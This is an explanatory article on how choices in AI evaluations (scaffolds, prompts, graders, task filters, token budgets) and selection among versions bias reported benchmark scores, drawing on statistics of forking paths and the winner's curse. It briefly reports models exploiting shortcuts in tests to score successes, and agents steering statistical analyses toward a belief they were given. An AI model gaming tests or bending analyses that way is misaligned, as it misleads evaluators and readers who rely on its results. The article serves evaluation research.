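# Changing an AI test after seeing its results: scaffolds, prompts, grading and task filters as hidden flexibility

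## How an AI test turns choices into a score

In an AI evaluation, someone gives a model a set of tasks, marks the results and combines the marks into a number. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks, so that different people can run it on different models. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers use them to compare products. Regulators and safety researchers use some of these scores to judge whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network.

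A model's test score depends partly on the software, instructions, marking rules and list of tasks used in the test, although readers tend to treat it as a fact about the model alone. People often adjust all four after seeing the first results. Some adjustments fix real faults, while others let the tester settle, in good faith or not, on a convenient number. The published score doesn't show which kind of adjustment was made.

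The harness is all the software that runs a test. It presents the tasks, runs the model, grades the output and records the result. The scaffold is the part of the harness that gives the model tools, memory, retries and a working loop. A model working inside a scaffold is an agent. Sources use these names differently. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "evaluation harness" for the whole and "agent harness" for the scaffold. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "harness" for the scaffold alone.

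### One task from start to finish

In an invented example from Anthropic, a coding agent has to fix a flaw in a program that lets users log in when they leave the password field empty.

Someone first writes the task and the checks for it. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) explains that each task in Terminal-Bench, a widely used set of command-line tasks, consists of an instruction, a sealed software environment, a suite of tests and a reference solution. The writer chooses how much to spell out. An audit of Terminal-Bench found a problem in which the instruction asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests look for it in one particular place. A competent agent can fail such a task by saving the script somewhere else. Anthropic advises that when a strong model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is more likely broken than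 too hard. This advice is sensible, but it also means that testers learn which tasks to rewrite by looking at scores.

The harness then wraps the task text in a prompt, which may tell the model what role to play, how to lay out its answer and whether to reason first. The tester also sets the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Testers have not agreed on these settings even for simple tests. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The wording differs in all four, and the default temperature is 0, 0.5 or 1. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature on one open model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, about as much as it varies between runs with the same settings. So on a short quiz with a modern reasoning model, the prompt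 may hardly matter.

The scaffold matters more. To fix the login, the agent must read files, edit them and run the program, and someone has decided which tools it gets, what it remembers of earlier steps, what happens when a command fails and when the loop stops. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that all these decisions affect the score, but the published score is labelled only with the model's name. Their effect varies between benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models on the same tasks. Reliability was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, though the low figure has a very wide margin of error.

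The tester then sets the agent's budget. Inspect, test software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has separate limits for messages, turns, time, money and tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). An agent that hits a limit halfway through the login fix may count as a failure. If the score is still rising at the highest budget tried, OpenAI recommends describing it as performance at that budget rather than as an upper limit.

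Once the model is running, attempts can fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench on its own computing cluster, as many as 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability. The tester can justify rerunning such an attempt, counting it as a failure or leaving it out.

A grader decides whether an answer counts as correct. It can be a string match, a test suite, a person or another model. For the login task, Anthropic lists five kinds of check, more than anyone would normally use: tests that empty passwords no longer work, a code-quality rubric applied by a language model, automatic code checks, a check of the security log, and a list of tools the agent should have used. Suppose the agent fixes the flaw and both password tests pass, but it never ran the project's own tests. The agent passes if only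 the password tests count and fails if every check must succeed. Under a weighted score, the result depends on the weights.

A language model that grades answers is called a judge model, and it has its own settings. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that judges were right 96.5% of the time on average when classifying answers as accurate or not. But a more detailed grading prompt reduced their leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and changing the judge shifted it by up to 56.1 points.

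Evaluators then apply a task filter, a rule that determines which tasks or attempts count towards the score. Sometimes the filter results from circumstances. When OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, it ran only 477 of the 500 problems because of what Epoch AI describes as infrastructure trouble. Other filters depend on judgment. The evaluator METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a set reliability. By OpenAI's account, the first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes exploited shortcuts in the tests, and disqualifying those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

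The last step is to combine the attempts into a score, which can be done in several ways. If an agent fixes the login in 75% of attempts and gets three attempts, its average is 75%, its chance of succeeding at least once is 98%, and its chance of succeeding all three times is 42%. Anthropic considers both of the last two measures useful, but for different products.

That makes eight steps. With only two reasonable options at each, there would be 256 versions of the test. Many would give nearly the same score, but nobody knows beforehand which ones.

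### Analytic flexibility

Analytic flexibility is the freedom to choose among several defensible ways to run or analyse a test. It is hidden when the report shows only the way the tester chose. Psychologists worked out the consequences well before anyone tested language models. The standard reference, *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011), calls this freedom "researcher degrees of freedom".

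Simmons and colleagues studied the significance test. By convention, a researcher reports an effect when a result at least as strong would occur by chance no more than 5% of the time if there were no effect. The false-positive rate should then be 5%. To check this, they ran 15,000 simulations. In each one, they drew random numbers from a single distribution, so that any difference between groups was due to chance, and let an imaginary researcher use four common freedoms. They counted a false positive whenever at least one of the resulting analyses was significant.

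| What the simulated researcher is free to do | False positives (nominal rate 5%) |
|---|---|
| Measure two related outcomes and report either one or their average | 9.5% |
| Test after 20 people per group and, if nothing shows, add 10 per group and test again | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment, or not at all | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
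| The first two freedoms together | 14.4% |
| The first three together | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

No single freedom looks alarming, but together they make a false finding more likely than not. The 60.7% figure applies to a researcher who uses every freedom and accepts any success, so it is not an estimate of how much published psychology is wrong.

Simmons and colleagues also did this with real people. They truthfully reported that, among 20 students, those who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than those who listened to an instrumental piece, a statistically significant difference after controlling for their fathers' ages. They left out that they had tested 34 students, used a third song, asked ten further questions and had not decided in advance when to stop collecting data. Without the adjustment for father's age, the difference was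 not significant.

They argued that ambiguous decisions and a wish for a result are enough to explain this without dishonesty, because people are good at persuading themselves that the convenient option is the right one. In roughly 30 articles, they found researchers using different rules to exclude reaction times as "too fast", including cut-offs of 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds. None of those cut-offs is wrong, and a task filter in an AI test is the same kind of rule.

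### Forking paths

*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that choices made after seeing the data can invalidate a test's stated error rate even if the researcher runs only one analysis. Let y be the data and φ the choices about exclusions, categories and comparisons. A researcher who fixes φ before seeing the data computes the test statistic T(y; φ), and the textbook error rate holds. A researcher who searches for a good result computes T for many values of φ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken thought researchers mostly compute T(y; φ(y)), a single result based on choices that depend on the data. Different data would have led them, just as reasonably, to another analysis.

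Gelman and Loken discuss a study that found women were more likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility. The study's researchers insisted that they had tested a single hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken believed them. But the researchers had combined red and pink, and a difference in pink alone would also have fit their theory. They compared days 6 to 14 of the cycle with all other days, while a similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. Each such choice seems like the only sensible one to researchers working with a single dataset.

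The number of analyses is therefore not enough information. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, criticized a statement from the American Statistical Association on this point, arguing that one also has to know what the researchers would have done if the data had been different. Likewise, a full list of every run in an AI test would not show what the tester would have done if the results had been different.

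Gelman and Loken grant that it is somewhat paradoxical to fault people for analyses they never did. They answer that a p-value depends on data that might have occurred, so anyone who relies on one must also accept questions about how they would have analyzed that data. They add that the problem fades when real differences are large, samples are large and measurement error is small. Forking paths therefore matter mainly when two models have close scores, and can mostly be ignored when one model solves 80% of tasks and the other solves 20%.

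Suppose a new model scores lower on the login test than its developers expected. An engineer reads the failed transcripts, finds that many runs hit the time limit, raises the limit and runs the test again. The fault was real, and the engineer fixed it honestly and made no other changes. But if the first score had been high, probably nobody would have read the transcripts, and a grader that was passing bad answers would not have been fixed.

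### From psychology to AI tests

*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech and colleagues, 2024) catalogues practices that fall short of fraud but can still undermine a reported result, mainly on language-model benchmarks. Several are machine-learning versions of the psychologists' freedoms. Researchers can choose the harness or the prompt after seeing which gives the better score. They can also tune prompts carefully for their own model but not for rival models, which skews the comparison without any tampering with their own model's score.

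*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) shows how much a test's set-up can change a model's score. Parupudi ran 12 open-weight models on the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 set-ups, all similar to ones in published use. The set-ups varied the order of the options, the format of the prompt and the method of extracting the answer. One model, gemma4-31b, scored between 31% and 89% depending on the set-up, and four different models came first under at least one set-up. That count slightly overstates the effect, because two of the four came first only once, by one question and by three. The study also did not test models on agent tasks.

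In his table of scores, ten of the 12 models were within about 1.5 points of their best score under the ordinary reference set-up. The worst set-up lowered every model's score by at least 15 points, and one model's by 57. This suggests that a tester who starts from a standard configuration can gain little by trying others, but a rival model tested in an unsuitable one can lose many points. When developers compare their own models with rivals, under-tuned rivals may therefore be a larger worry than extra tuning of the developer's own model, at least on tests like these.

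Tuning is sometimes legitimate. Elicitation means working on prompts, tools and budget to get the best performance a model is capable of. If the question is whether a model could help an attacker, too little elicitation can make the model look safer than it is. OpenAI wants the strongest credible set-up for claims about what a system can do. For claims that one system beats another, it wants the same tasks, scoring and budget for both, and either a shared scaffold or a standard set that the tester picks in advance. Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model risks hill-climbing, which means adjusting it against the test itself until the score rises. A week of prompt work can therefore be good practice when measuring what one model can do but distort a comparison between models, and readers cannot tell from the score alone which kind of claim it was meant to support.

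### When the developer runs the test

These concerns apply most strongly when developers test their own models. The developer makes every choice, sees the results first, has a commercial interest in how they look and publishes one number. How large a bias this can produce is a statistical question. The usual remedy is to fix the choices in advance, which is called preregistration, but AI developers rarely do this.

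Readers seldom have a second score to compare with a published one. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 published results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. They also looked at 180 pairs that both the developer and an outsider had reported, and checked whether the reports included the basic settings needed to rerun the test. On average, the outsiders' reports included 16.6% of those settings, while the developers' reports included none.

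Epoch AI, however, found no significant difference between published GPQA-Diamond scores and its own runs for any of eight leading models, one per company. GPT-5, for instance, scored 85.7% in OpenAI's results and 84.5% in Epoch's. Developers reported seven of the eight published scores, and six of those seven were higher than Epoch's, by 0.4 to 2.8 points. With standard errors of two to three points, those differences could easily be due to chance. The comparison would have revealed large inflation, but it is hard to tell slight, well-meant selection from chance.

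But GPQA-Diamond is about as simple as a test gets, with four options, one right answer and little or no scaffold. Agent tests have far more to adjust, and their results come with the least disclosure. None of the agent results that Reuel and colleagues collected included either the evaluation plan or the limits on the run.

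## How choosing among several versions biases a score

A tester who runs several versions of a test and reports the highest score will, on average, overstate what the model can do, even if every version is sound and nobody cheats. The size of the error depends on the number of tasks, the number of versions and how similar the versions are.

### The best of several versions

Start with a single version. The tasks in a benchmark are a sample of all the tasks of that kind that someone might have written, and a model can be lucky or unlucky in the sample. Let n be the number of tasks and p the model's true pass rate, meaning the share of all such tasks that it would pass. Each task adds a 1 or a 0 to the total, with variance p(1−p), and averaging over n independent tasks divides that variance by n. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the score and the truth, is the square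 root of the result:

standard error = √(p(1−p)/n)

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates a standard error of 4 points for a model that gets half the questions right on a 164-question test. For 500 tasks and a true pass rate of 70%, the standard error is 2.05 points.

Suppose the tester runs a second version, no better or worse than the first, with independent errors. The higher of the two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average is right in the long run, but the gap is never negative, so the higher score is too high, on average, by half the average gap. If the errors follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve, this excess is 0.56 standard errors, and it grows with each further version. The multipliers below follow from a table in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian,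 2026).

| Equally good, independent versions | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | The same on 500 tasks at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.8 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.6 points |

A tester who reports the best of 20 versions will therefore report a score of about 73.8% for a model whose true score is 70%. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. *Valuing Winners* (2026) traces it to Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of the highest estimate is at least as large as the highest true value, because the maximum is a convex function.

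The multiplier grows slowly with the number of versions. Five versions already produce more than 60% of the excess that 20 do, so a tester who casually tried a handful of prompts isn't much safer than one who searched hard.

Even slight inflation of a score matters when competing tools score close together. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) examines a comparison of tools that automatically choose and tune a machine-learning model. One tool, Orcetra, reported its best score from many evaluations on the test data. Across 382 datasets, its median lead over the better of two rivals was 0.10 percentage points. On 78% of the datasets, the gap between Orcetra and the better rival was smaller than the inflation that the formula predicts.

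### Versions that share tasks

The multipliers apply when the versions' errors are independent, but testers usually run all their versions on the same tasks. An easy set of tasks raises every version's score, and a shared increase doesn't affect which version scores highest.

Each version's error has a part common to all versions and a part of its own. If the errors of any two versions have correlation ρ, the common part accounts for a share ρ of the variance and the separate part for 1−ρ. Only the separate part affects which version scores highest. Its standard deviation is √(1−ρ) times that of the whole error, so the excess from picking the highest score shrinks by the same factor. At ρ = 0.8 the factor is 0.45, and the best of 20 versions gains about 1.7 points instead of 3.8.

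The 0.8 figure is only an illustration, but a high correlation is plausible. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) predicts positive correlations even between unrelated models, because models tend to do badly on the same questions. Scores from the same model under two prompts should be more strongly correlated.

Viakhirev and colleagues measured this effect by testing eight versions of a set-up for one small open model. The versions differed in temperature, the number of worked examples in the prompt and whether the model reasoned first. They scored all eight on 4,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and treated those scores as the true ones. Then they drew small random tests from the 4,000 questions and picked the highest-scoring version on each. When all eight versions answered the same 64 questions, the winning score was 3.1 points too high on average.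 When the 64 questions were split so that each version got eight of its own, it was 18.9 points too high. The smaller samples explain some of the difference, since going from 64 questions to eight multiplies the standard error by 2.8, but sharing the questions accounts for much of the rest.

Leaderboards have the same problem, because sorting models by score favors the lucky ones. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the bias by repeatedly resampling a benchmark's tasks, ranking the models again and measuring how far each winner's new score exceeded its original one. On SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks and 173 entries, two systems shared the lead at 79.2%, which they estimated was 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in that benchmark's top score in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from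 0.09 to 3.86 points.

The correction adjusts only for the luck that helps a score rank highly. If a developer submitted the best of several private runs, that choice would inflate the score further.

### When the convenient score is low

Developers benefit from a high score on a coding benchmark. But they may benefit from a low score on a test of whether a model could help someone break into a computer network, because a high score can delay a release or oblige them to add safeguards. A researcher who wants to demonstrate a danger may prefer the highest score on the same test.

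Choosing the lowest score biases the result downward by as much as choosing the highest biases it upward. Suppose a dangerous-capability test has 40 tasks and the model's true pass rate is 50%, which gives a standard error of 7.9 points. The lowest of five independent versions will fall 1.16 standard errors below the true rate on average, or about 9 points, so the reported score will average about 41%. If the versions share their tasks and ρ is 0.8, it will average about 46%.

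Errors of this size can change a decision. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 45% or more. This model would score below 45% on a single run of the 40-task test 21% of the time, but the lowest score from five independent versions would be below 45% about 70% of the time.

Reporting the highest of five scores would overstate the result by the same 9 points. In a test for dangerous capabilities, overstating is usually the safer mistake, but a company that compares this year's maximum with last year's single run will see progress that didn't happen.

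The bias is largest on small tests because the standard error falls only with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. For a model at 50%, the best or worst score from five independent versions is off by about 9.2 points on 40 tasks, 2.6 points on 500 and 1.3 points on 2,000. Agent tests tend to be small, since each task needs its own environment and checks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, which gives a standard error of 5.3 points for a model that passes half of them.

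The normal approximation is least accurate for very small tests and for scores near 0% or 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) plots the usual error bars for a 15-question mathematics test, and some have zero width while others extend below 0% or above 100%. The excess can also be smaller than the formula predicts, because a score can't go above 100%. For three groups of simple classifiers that were all more than 95% accurate, with eight test items each, Viakhirev and colleagues found excesses of 2.1 to 2.4 points where a normal model predicted 7.6 to 7.9. The approximation is good for the 40-task test at 50%.

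### Luck and real differences

So far the versions have been equally good, but in practice some are better than others. An agent with a longer time limit may finish more tasks, and that advantage would carry over to new tasks. The winner's lead is then partly real and partly due to luck.

Suppose the versions' true pass rates vary with standard deviation τ, luck adds an independent error with standard deviation σ, and both are normally distributed. On average, a share τ²/(τ²+σ²) of the top-scoring version's lead over the average version is real. In the example of 500 tasks and ρ = 0.8, σ is about 0.9 points. If τ is 2 points, the top-scoring of 20 versions will lead the average version by about 4.1 points, of which 3.4 are real and 0.7 are luck. If τ is only half a point, the lead will be about 2 points, and most of it will be luck.

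Choosing the top scorer among several set-ups can find a good one while overstating its score. Among the eight set-ups of Viakhirev and colleagues, the version that won on 64 shared questions was, on average, only 0.4 points worse than the best of the eight, but its winning score was about 3 points too high.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, draw the same distinction for automatic prompt search, between asking which prompt looked best on the questions used in the search and asking how well the chosen prompt will do on new ones. The two answers agree only if there was no search. Answering the second question requires tasks that were not used to choose the prompt.

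A real difference here just means one that would show up again on new tasks, and it may not reflect ability. A version with a lenient grader, for example, will keep its advantage however many times the test is repeated, so repetition removes luck but can't show whether a version measures the right thing.

Differences between set-ups can also change which model comes first, as they did in Parupudi's multiple-choice tests. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran three open models of similar size on five benchmarks for properties such as truthfulness, social bias and needless refusal. They varied the prompt, the sampling settings, the number of worked examples and the scoring method, using options they could trace to existing practice, which gave up to 48 set-ups per benchmark. On every benchmark, changing the set-up alone reversed the order of at least one pair of models. On XSTest,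 which measures needless refusal, all six possible orderings appeared. The models were small and compressed to run on consumer hardware, and each benchmark contributed fewer than 300 questions, so some reversals between close scores could be due to chance. But every set-up used the same questions, and Li and colleagues averaged five runs wherever the sampling was random, so chance is unlikely to explain all the reversals.

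### Which errors shrink with more data

An ordinary confidence interval shows only how much the score would vary with a new sample of tasks if the set-up stayed fixed. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats the set-up as another source of error and estimates how much each part contributes.

The method needs a small pilot in which the tester runs every combination of several prompts, judge models and tasks, and repeats each run. A statistical model then divides the variation in scores among tasks, prompts, judges, their combinations and run-to-run noise. The combinations matter because a judge may be strict only on certain tasks. For agents, Messing counts each harness as a separate prompt variant.

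Once the tester knows the size of each part, a formula predicts the variance of the final score for any design. With N tasks, V prompts, M judges and R repeats, and leaving out temperature, it is roughly:

variance = tasks/N + prompts/V + judges/M + (tasks × prompts)/NV + (tasks × judges)/NM + (prompts × judges)/VM + noise/NVMR

Each name stands for the variance from that source. Adding tasks shrinks only the terms divided by N. If a tester uses one prompt and one judge (V = M = 1), the variance from prompts, from judges and from their combination stays the same however many tasks the test contains.

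Ordinary intervals can therefore get worse as the data grow. Messing showed this with 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for one. Three language models judged the same matches, each with five prompt wordings. The target was the average over all 15 combinations of judge and prompt, but each ordinary 95% interval came from only one combination. With 100 matches, the intervals contained the target about as often as they should. With 2,000, they contained it only 78% of the time, because the extra data narrowed each interval around the result for its own judge and prompt, which differed from the average.

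The largest source of variance depends on the test. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark that uses judge models, the three terms involving judges made up 73% of the variance, while prompt wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice test graded with an answer key instead of a judge, the questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and all the prompt terms together for 2.7%.

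That last figure depends on Messing's decision to exclude a fifth MMLU prompt he had tried. The prompt didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, and many of the responses were cut off before they gave an answer. He excluded it because it changed the answer format. If he had kept it and marked the cut-off responses wrong, the prompt share would have been 70%. The exclusion is reasonable, and he discloses it, but any estimate of how much prompts matter depends on a judgment about which prompts are acceptable.

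Messing reanalysed 22,198 agent attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 17 models under six harnesses. The effect of switching harness varied between models, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The leaderboard's published intervals reflect only variation between repeated runs on the same 89 tasks, and they don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. With variation between tasks and harnesses included, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs, though this doesn't show that the models are equally good. Someone who will use only the leaderboard's own harness can reasonably leave out the variation between harnesses, but someone who wants to know which model is better at command-line work in general needs to include it.

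The best-of-k calculation uses the same quantities. The expected excess is the multiplier for k versions times the standard deviation of the pipeline's noise. Messing calculated it for k = 27 because other researchers had documented that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the top scorer. On the arena's chess-like rating scale, a developer could expect to gain 45 points from luck in human voting, and 56 if a single judge model with a single prompt replaced the voters. He then projected the figures to 3,464 votes per model, the usual number at launch. The gain under human voting fell to 10 points because more votes reduce sampling luck. With the single judge it was still 41, because more votes don't remove the judge's quirks, and a developer who tries enough variants can still benefit from them. Averaging over three judges and five prompts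 reduced the gain to 7.

### Agents that search many analyses

Messing's method requires someone to plan the alternatives. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had AI agents generate them. They studied statistical analysis of ordinary datasets rather than AI testing, but they could record every step of the search, which is rarely possible with human analysts.

In their main case, Miao and colleagues asked agents whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state, and gave them survey data that 42 human research teams had already used to study the same question. Human teams with anti-immigration views had tended to find that immigration lowers support, and teams with pro-immigration views that it raises support. Each agent's instructions included a short paragraph stating a belief for or against immigration, then told it to analyse the data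 rigorously. No instruction asked for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, looking back at its earlier results as it went, then chose one of the 100 to report.

The gap between the effects reported by the two groups of agents was 72% as large as the gap between the two groups of human teams. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real connection to people's attitudes, the two groups of agents still differed in the expected direction, but by less.

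According to the logs, the two groups got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap then widened each round as the agents decided what to try next, and again when they picked a model to report. One anti-immigration agent saw a negative association and took it as evidence. A pro-immigration agent saw much the same association, attributed it to differences between countries and added an adjustment for them. That adjustment is standard, and it is also a good example of what Gelman and Loken meant by forking paths.

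Most of the reports passed review. The agents produced 160 final reports across four research questions, and a different AI system found no major methodological error in 137 of them (86%). Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics examined 40 of the reports, with three reviewers for each, and a majority passed 31 (78%). These rates need some caution because another agent had already repaired faults in the statistical inference before the review, and the human reviewers agreed with one another only modestly. The human reviewers also saw only a summary of the chosen analysis, much as readers of a published paper would, and the summaries did not show the other 99 models. But most people who read a benchmark score are in the same position.

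Miao and colleagues argue that AI-assisted research poses a larger danger by making it cheap to select among sound analyses than by producing many bad ones. A run of 100 models took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so anyone can afford to keep running analyses until one gives a convenient result.

If the versions differ only by luck, easy search gains little, since going from 20 versions to 1,000 raises the best-of-k multiplier only from 1.87 to about 3.2. But the agents learned from each round which choices moved the result, rather than drawing versions at random, and choices with a real and repeatable effect can move it much further than luck can. A developer could use an agent to adjust a harness in the same way.

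They also argue that agents make searches easier to inspect, because software can log every step. This is true when researchers set up an experiment to keep the logs. But a developer who searches privately can delete them, so outsiders need a way to judge a reported result without having seen the search.

### The m-value and its limits

The m-value, short for multiverse value, is Miao and colleagues' attempt at this. A p-value holds the analysis fixed and asks how unusual the result would be under repeated sampling of the data. The m-value holds the data fixed and asks how unusual the result is among the analyses that someone might reasonably have run. Let Π be a probability distribution over those analyses, T the result of an analysis drawn from Π, and t the reported result. Then:

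m = 2 × the smaller of Pr(T ≤ t) and Pr(T ≥ t)

The factor of two allows for extreme results in either direction. If the reported analysis is a random draw from Π, the m-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it will be below 0.05 in 5% of cases.

Nobody can list every reasonable analysis, so Miao and colleagues estimate Π from a sample, using a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. They ran agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral instructions, logged the roughly 6,000 models the agents fitted, and kept the 4,392 that passed review. To estimate the m-value, they find the fraction of those models with results at least as high as the reported one and the fraction with results at least as low, then double the smaller fraction. The reference set cost about $100 and can be reused for every claim about the same question.

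Miao and colleagues then placed 897 analyses by the human teams in this distribution. If the human analyses had been random draws from it, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant analyses, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

The result is consistent with that explanation, but also with the human teams having different habits from the agents. About 20% of the human analyses used types of statistical model that the agents never tried. An analysis can fall in the tail of the agents' distribution because its author searched for an extreme result or because the author came from a field with other conventions, and the m-value can't be used to determine which.

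This follows from the definition, in which m has no meaning until someone declares Π by deciding which analyses count as plausible and how often each would occur. Miao and colleagues told their agents to vary seven kinds of choice. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) contrasts this with a study by Bertran and colleagues, who gave their agents freer instructions and found that about a third of 1,120 recovered items didn't fit their fixed list of categories. Miao and colleagues rebuilt their reference set with another company's agent and model, and the two versions agreed on 93% of the cases below 0.05. This agreement is reassuring about the choice of agent but doesn't test the choice of the seven categories.

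An unusual result can also be the correct one. Suppose 19 of 20 versions of an agent test share a time limit that cuts off attempts that would have succeeded, and the twentieth fixes the limit. The corrected score will look suspicious because it lies at the edge of the distribution. A score in the middle can also be wrong if all 20 versions use the same faulty grader.

Miao and colleagues suggest extending the method to AI evaluations, where people also choose among benchmarks, software and metrics. Their agents could fit another statistical model to the same survey for less than two cents, but testing a new scaffold or prompt costs more because the AI model has to run on every task again. Testers will often be able to afford only a few dozen versions, which limits what an m-value can detect. With 20 versions, including the reported one, the smallest possible estimate is 0.1, even when the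 developer has reported the highest score.

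## Changing the scaffold, the prompt or the budget

Changing the prompt, the scaffold or the budget changes what the model can do during the test. This can move its score by tens of points, far more than luck usually does on a test of reasonable size.

### Prompts and tools

A prompt affects how the model works and whether the grader recognises the result. An instruction to reason first may lead to a better answer. An instruction to finish with the letter of the chosen option doesn't improve the reasoning, but without it a string-matching grader may fail a correct answer. Coding tests have a similar problem. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a set-up in which the prompt tells the model not to modify a project's tests, because the grader will run the original ones. Without that warning, a model might rename a method as part of a sensible repair and then fail the original tests.

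On GPQA-Diamond, Epoch AI found no clear effect from prompt wording or temperature, but other tests are more sensitive. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports that prompt design changed accuracy by 5 to 9 points, raising it on some types of task and lowering it on others. So a tester can't rely on one good prompt for every task.

Removing tools had a much larger effect in the same study. On MatSciBench, a set of materials-science problems, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 74% with tools and 38% without them. Many engineering problems need calculation, which a model without tools must do in text instead of by running a program.

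A coding agent's score depends on how its tools are designed as well as on whether it has them. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes SWE-agent, a scaffold with a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, an editor that checks code for errors and a directory search tool. Models do better with these than with ordinary shell commands. But some models in Epoch AI's runs often failed to call the tools correctly, and so failed the task. DeepSeek's R1-0528 solved 33% of the problems with Epoch's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. Different organisations ran the two tests, so the scaffold may not explain the whole gap. In later comparisons, Epoch AI found that switching only the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

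### Retries and limits

A scaffold can let an agent submit an answer, reconsider and submit another. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt and compared two versions of the scaffold. One only confirmed that it had saved the answer. The other reported whether the answer was correct and stopped the attempt after a fully correct one. Repeated submission improved scores on every benchmark where they studied it, and the correctness feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) and SWE-Bench Pro (coding).

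Whether such feedback is fair depends on what the test is for. An attacker breaking into a computer soon finds out if an attack has worked, so a test that tells the agent this is realistic. But someone asking a medical question usually isn't told whether the answer is right, so a model that can keep guessing until the scaffold accepts an answer will look more reliable than it would be in practice.

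Token limits matter most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a skilled human would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which can make a model look incapable of tasks it might finish with more tokens. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

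Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's scores levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and help little when feedback is weak or absent.

The limit also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI estimates the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the leading models, that estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the limit went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more than older ones, so the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. A small budget holds back the newest models most, even when every model gets the same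 one. A developer with the newest model therefore has a reason to prefer a comparison at a large budget, and its rivals at a small one.

Sometimes a tester changes a setting and the change doesn't take effect. When Epoch AI reached one open model through an intermediary service, the company hosting the model did not receive the correct reasoning setting, and the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels. Someone relying on the configuration file would have concluded that extra reasoning didn't help.

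### Memory between steps

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the scaffold has to send it the history each time, and someone has to decide what that history includes. Many models write private reasoning before they reply, and the scaffold can send that reasoning back on the next turn or discard it. When the history grows too long, the scaffold can drop the oldest messages (rolling truncation) or replace them with a summary (compaction).

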